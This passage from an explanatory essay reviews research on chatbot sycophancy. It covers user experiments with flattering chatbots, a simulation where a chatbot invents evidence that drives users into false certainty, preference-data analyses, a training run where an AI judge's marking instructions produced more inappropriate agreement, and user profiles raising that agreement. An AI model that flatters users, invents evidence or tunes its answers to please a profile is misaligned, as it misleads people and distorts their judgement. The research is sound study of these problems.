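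Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more, were 13% more willing to use it again, and rated its quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Judging from the reported margin of error, if one user of each chatbot were picked at random, the flattering chatbot would get a higher rating than the critical one about 59% of the time. This preference is modest but slightly stronger than the one in the worked example.

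However, the study compared two extremes. According to an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it condemned them unfairly. The experiments show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but they did not test how people would rate a tactful reply that acknowledged both sides.

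After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot also considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally. Labelling a reply as AI-written would therefore do little to protect people.

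Repeated agreement may do more harm than a single conversation suggests. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational but trusting user who starts out undecided about some fact. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. A sycophantic reply presents whatever evidence best supports that opinion, even if the chatbot has to invent it. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% confident of something false. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the risk was measurably higher than with none. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. The simulation shows how such a spiral can happen,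 but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real people, who differ from this ideal user in many ways.

### The preference data at Meta

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, start from the premise that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They looked for agreement in three human preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had made the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared replies from two models and voted. In Community Alignment, which was intended to capture differences in values, people in five countries chose among four replies.

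A language model extracted the user's claims, judged whether each was valid, and graded each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 examples, its judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time. The table compares each preferred reply with the rejected one.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
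|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the second column minus the fourth, in percentage points. Much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For example, the gap for valid factual claims was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena.

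The datasets differed most when the user had made an invalid moral claim or misjudged another person. The gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The first figure is alarming but imprecise. The researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and if this one had only slightly more, the margin of error would be at least 15 points. The user's tone also mattered in Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, the preferred replies were slightly less agreeable than the others (−3.5).

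People also seem to dislike unwarranted criticism, perhaps more than they like flattery. In 8.5% of Chatbot Arena pairs, exactly one reply challenged a claim that deserved support, and voters chose the other reply about three-quarters of the time. A reward model trained on those votes can correctly learn that unwarranted challenges are bad, but it may learn the simpler rule that any challenge to the user is bad.

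*ELEPHANT* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the advice experiments, found a similar pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### How far the two papers conflict

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story in which human preferences teach models to flatter. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Shapira and colleagues, which covers only what happens on prompts with a false claim if raters favour agreement. The overall gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points include agreement with true claims, so they are the wrong numbers to put into the theorem.

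Pairs in which exactly one reply agreed when it shouldn't have are a closer match. In Chatbot Arena, voters preferred the wrongly agreeing reply in 10.9% of all pairs and the other reply in 8.8%, a split of about 55 to 45, the same as in the worked example. The next table applies the formula to all three datasets, for a model that starts by agreeing wrongly 30% of the time.

| Dataset | Split in favour of wrong agreement | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
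|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58–42 | 37% | 68% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55–45 | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | 50–50 | 30% | 32% | 33% |

A preference that looks weak in the data can thus become strong in a trained model, at least in two of the three datasets. These are illustrations, not forecasts. The replies in each pair also differed in length, accuracy and style, so the splits don't isolate the effect of agreement, and a real reward model would learn from all those differences. On the other hand, different AI judges agreed only moderately about which replies were inappropriate, and random grading errors would make the preference look closer to even than it is.

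The papers are mostly consistent but differ in emphasis. Shapira and colleagues concentrate on prompts where the reward goes wrong, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues average over all kinds of claims and stress how often people had good reason to prefer agreement. The Meta study did not train any model on the three datasets, so it can't show that the small gaps stay small during training.

Community Alignment suggests that developers can avoid much of the problem by collecting preferences differently. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts doesn't explain the pattern well, because the gap is larger in HH-RLHF, where workers judged as if they had made the request, than in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted. Three people who worked on the Meta paper also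 helped create Community Alignment, so an independent check of its good result would be useful.

Training the same model on each dataset with the same η would test both papers at once. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes another approach, measuring sycophancy after every stage of training in three sets of publicly released models. Before any training on instructions or preferences, however, only 15% to 48% of the models' answers were coherent and relevant, so there is little to compare the later stages with.

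### Sycophancy from an AI judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one training experiment, with an AI judge in place of human preferences. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to mislead a judge. Claude Opus then wrote marking instructions for each value, without any mention of sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

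The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with GRPO under each set of instructions, and again under instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew throughout training:

| Training steps | Average difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end, all 20 values had produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, with the largest difference (5.98 points) for supportiveness. The theorem predicts this kind of growth, although the effect was modest and still increasing when the experiment stopped. For another 20 values, chosen at random, the differences went both ways, so a typical value may do no harm. A developer who asks an AI judge to reward "relatable" memes should still read the judge's marking instructions, in case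 "relatable" has come to mean agreeing with the audience.

### Tuning to one person's taste

A meme generator that learns one person's sense of humour needs some record of that person, and this record can make the model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, on 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim. Each message drew on some aspect of the user's character. For example, a political conservative might make a claim that would feel partisan to dispute.

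Without further information, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this by 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user.

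The effect was weaker when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message, with an increase of only 2.42 points over the starting rate. A long conversation that revealed a user's character raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even without a profile, including when the conversation came from a different user. The effect on real users is probably smaller, because the profiles were artificial and unusually explicit, and the researchers had written the messages to exploit them.

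Training on each person's reactions could add to this. Suppose half of a generator's users prefer agreement to correction 70 to 30, and the other half prefer correction by the same margin. A single reward model for everyone would score agreement and correction equally, so a generator that starts by agreeing 30% of the time would stay there. A reward model that takes the user's identity as input would learn each half's preference. With η at 3, the generator would then agree with the first half 84% of the time and with the second half 3% of the time. Both halves would get more of what they prefer, but the first half would be corrected only about 16% of the time, down from 70%.

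Much of this is harmless with jokes. Someone who loves puns about cheese has made no claim that needs correcting, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider it appropriate to respect a real preference. Problems start when a profile mixes taste with belief. If a profile shows that a user likes dry humour and distrusts vaccines, the generator may write a dry meme with a false claim about vaccines, and that user may well share it.

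The researchers suggest that systems with a memory should summarise user profiles differently or leave them out when a task calls for factual correction. A meme developer could go further and store only what affects the style of a joke, such as favourite formats, subjects and degree of silliness, leaving out the user's politics, health and opinions of other people. Political jokes would suffer, because they depend on knowing where the audience stands. Even a record of style alone might reveal some beliefs, since a model can often guess a person's politics from the memes they enjoy.
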